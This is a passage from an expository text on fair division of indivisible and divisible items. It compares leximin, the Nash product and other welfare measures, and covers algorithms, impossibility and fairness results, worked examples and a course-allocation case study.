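Because all strict measures agree, an algorithm can use whichever is easiest to compute. Zhu and colleagues assign a penalty of 0 to a person's first item, 1 to the second, 2 to the third and so on, and minimise the total. The total penalties for the three allocations in the table are 6, 4 and 3. The algorithm treats the problem as a flow from items to people and places one item at a time by the available route that adds least to the total penalty, moving earlier items where necessary. For m items and n people, the running time is at most proportional to m²n, so doubling both numbers multiplies this limit by eight.

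The agreement also holds when people can share every item and have additive values. Each person's utility is the same in all the best allocations. In the second version of the example, Ben and Cara would split item 5 and have 1.5 each. To find such an allocation, Zhu and colleagues cut every item into 2n² equal pieces and run the first algorithm on the pieces. The result shows which people and items belong in each layer, and the layer's items are then shared equally among its members. The running time is at most proportional to m²n⁵, which grows much faster with the number of people but is lower than the bound for the linear programming method they compare it with.

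Bissias and colleagues work with submodular values and use an algorithm called Yankee Swap, which starts with no seats assigned and builds a leximin allocation. At each turn, the student with the fewest courses takes a seat that adds to their utility. If no such seat is free, the student may take one from somebody who can replace it, possibly by taking a seat from a third student, as long as the chain ends with a free seat. They adapted the algorithm to search through about 100 courses instead of roughly 10,000 individual seats. They tested it with preferences they collected from computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where students normally enrol in order of seniority and choose from whatever is left.

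### A case for leximin without the transfer principle

Many survey respondents reject Pigou–Dalton transfers, so it is useful to know whether leximin has other support here. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives an example with two people and eight items. One person wants items 1 to 4 and the other wants items 3 to 8. Leximin gives each person four items they want, or (4, 4). Giving the first person only items 1 and 2 and the second person the rest results in (2, 6). Both allocations have the same total and leave neither person envying the other's bundle, so efficiency and the absence of envy do not settle the choice.

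Brandl and colleagues prove that, with binary additive values, only rules that always select a leximin allocation can satisfy five conditions:

- Removing one item from another person's bundle is always enough to end any envy of it.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.
- Renaming the items does not change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out every item that somebody wants, and no others.
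- The allocation stays the same if a person stops wanting an item they did not receive.

None of these conditions involves transfers, so someone who doubts the transfer principle but wants a rule that people cannot manipulate has a separate reason to choose (4, 4). The argument supports the Nash product as much as leximin, because the two rules select the same allocations.

### Where the agreement ends

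The measures agree only about which allocations are best. Zhu and colleagues compare (0, 5, 9) with (2, 2, 10), which both add up to 14. The sum of squares is lower for the first, 106 against 108, but the Gini coefficient is lower for the second, 0.38 against 0.43. If a seniority rule or a quota rules out the best allocations, the planner may have to choose between allocations like these.

The agreement can also fail when people can share some items but not others. In an example with four people and six items, two of them divisible, Zhu and colleagues find that leximin selects utilities of (2, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3). Minimising the largest utility, then the second largest and so on, selects (1, 5/3, 5/3, 5/3) instead. The first and fourth people want the same indivisible item, and transferring it overshoots equality. The two Lorenz curves cross, and the Gini coefficient is the same for both.

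The measures disagree much more when people value items by different amounts. Benabbou and colleagues give an example with two people, four items and additive values. One person values three of the items at 1 each and the fourth at 0, while the other values all four at 3 each. The fourth item goes to the second person, so the planner only has to divide the other three.

| Items for the first person | Utilities | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
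|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 12) | **12** | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 9) | 10 | **4** | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 6) | 8 | 3.86 | **12** | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | 3.46 | 9 | **3** |

Each measure selects a different division, and leximin selects the same one as the minimum. The transfer principle cannot rank any two of the divisions, because their totals all differ. Leximin now halves the total and creates considerable envy, because the second person has one item worth 3 and values the first person's bundle at 9, or at 6 with an item removed. Under the Nash product, neither person envies the other.

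The Nash product has this advantage for any additive values, guaranteeing that removing one item is enough to end envy. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) reports that no other rule that adds up a score for each person guarantees this, even when every item has one of only two values, although some others do if all utilities are whole numbers. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) shows that the Nash product has stronger fairness guarantees with two values per person, but that these weaken sharply with three.

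Computation also becomes harder. Benabbou and colleagues prove that finding a leximin or Nash allocation for two people is NP-hard when items can have any values, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In their proof, both people assign the same value to each item, so finding the fairest division means checking whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is itself NP-hard.

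The disagreement in the table depends on the judgement that a wanted item is worth three times as much to the second person. If the planner counts every wanted item as 1 for both people, leximin, the Nash product and the sum of square roots all select (2, 2), which gives each person two items. The tests therefore agree in the binary model partly because it gives a wanted item the same value for everyone who wants it. That may be reasonable for identical kindergarten places, but it is harder to accept for courses, which the Massachusetts students rated from 1 to 7, with 8 reserved for courses their degree required. A planner who reduces these ratings to yes or no gives a place that one student needs to graduate the same value as a place that another would merely enjoy.
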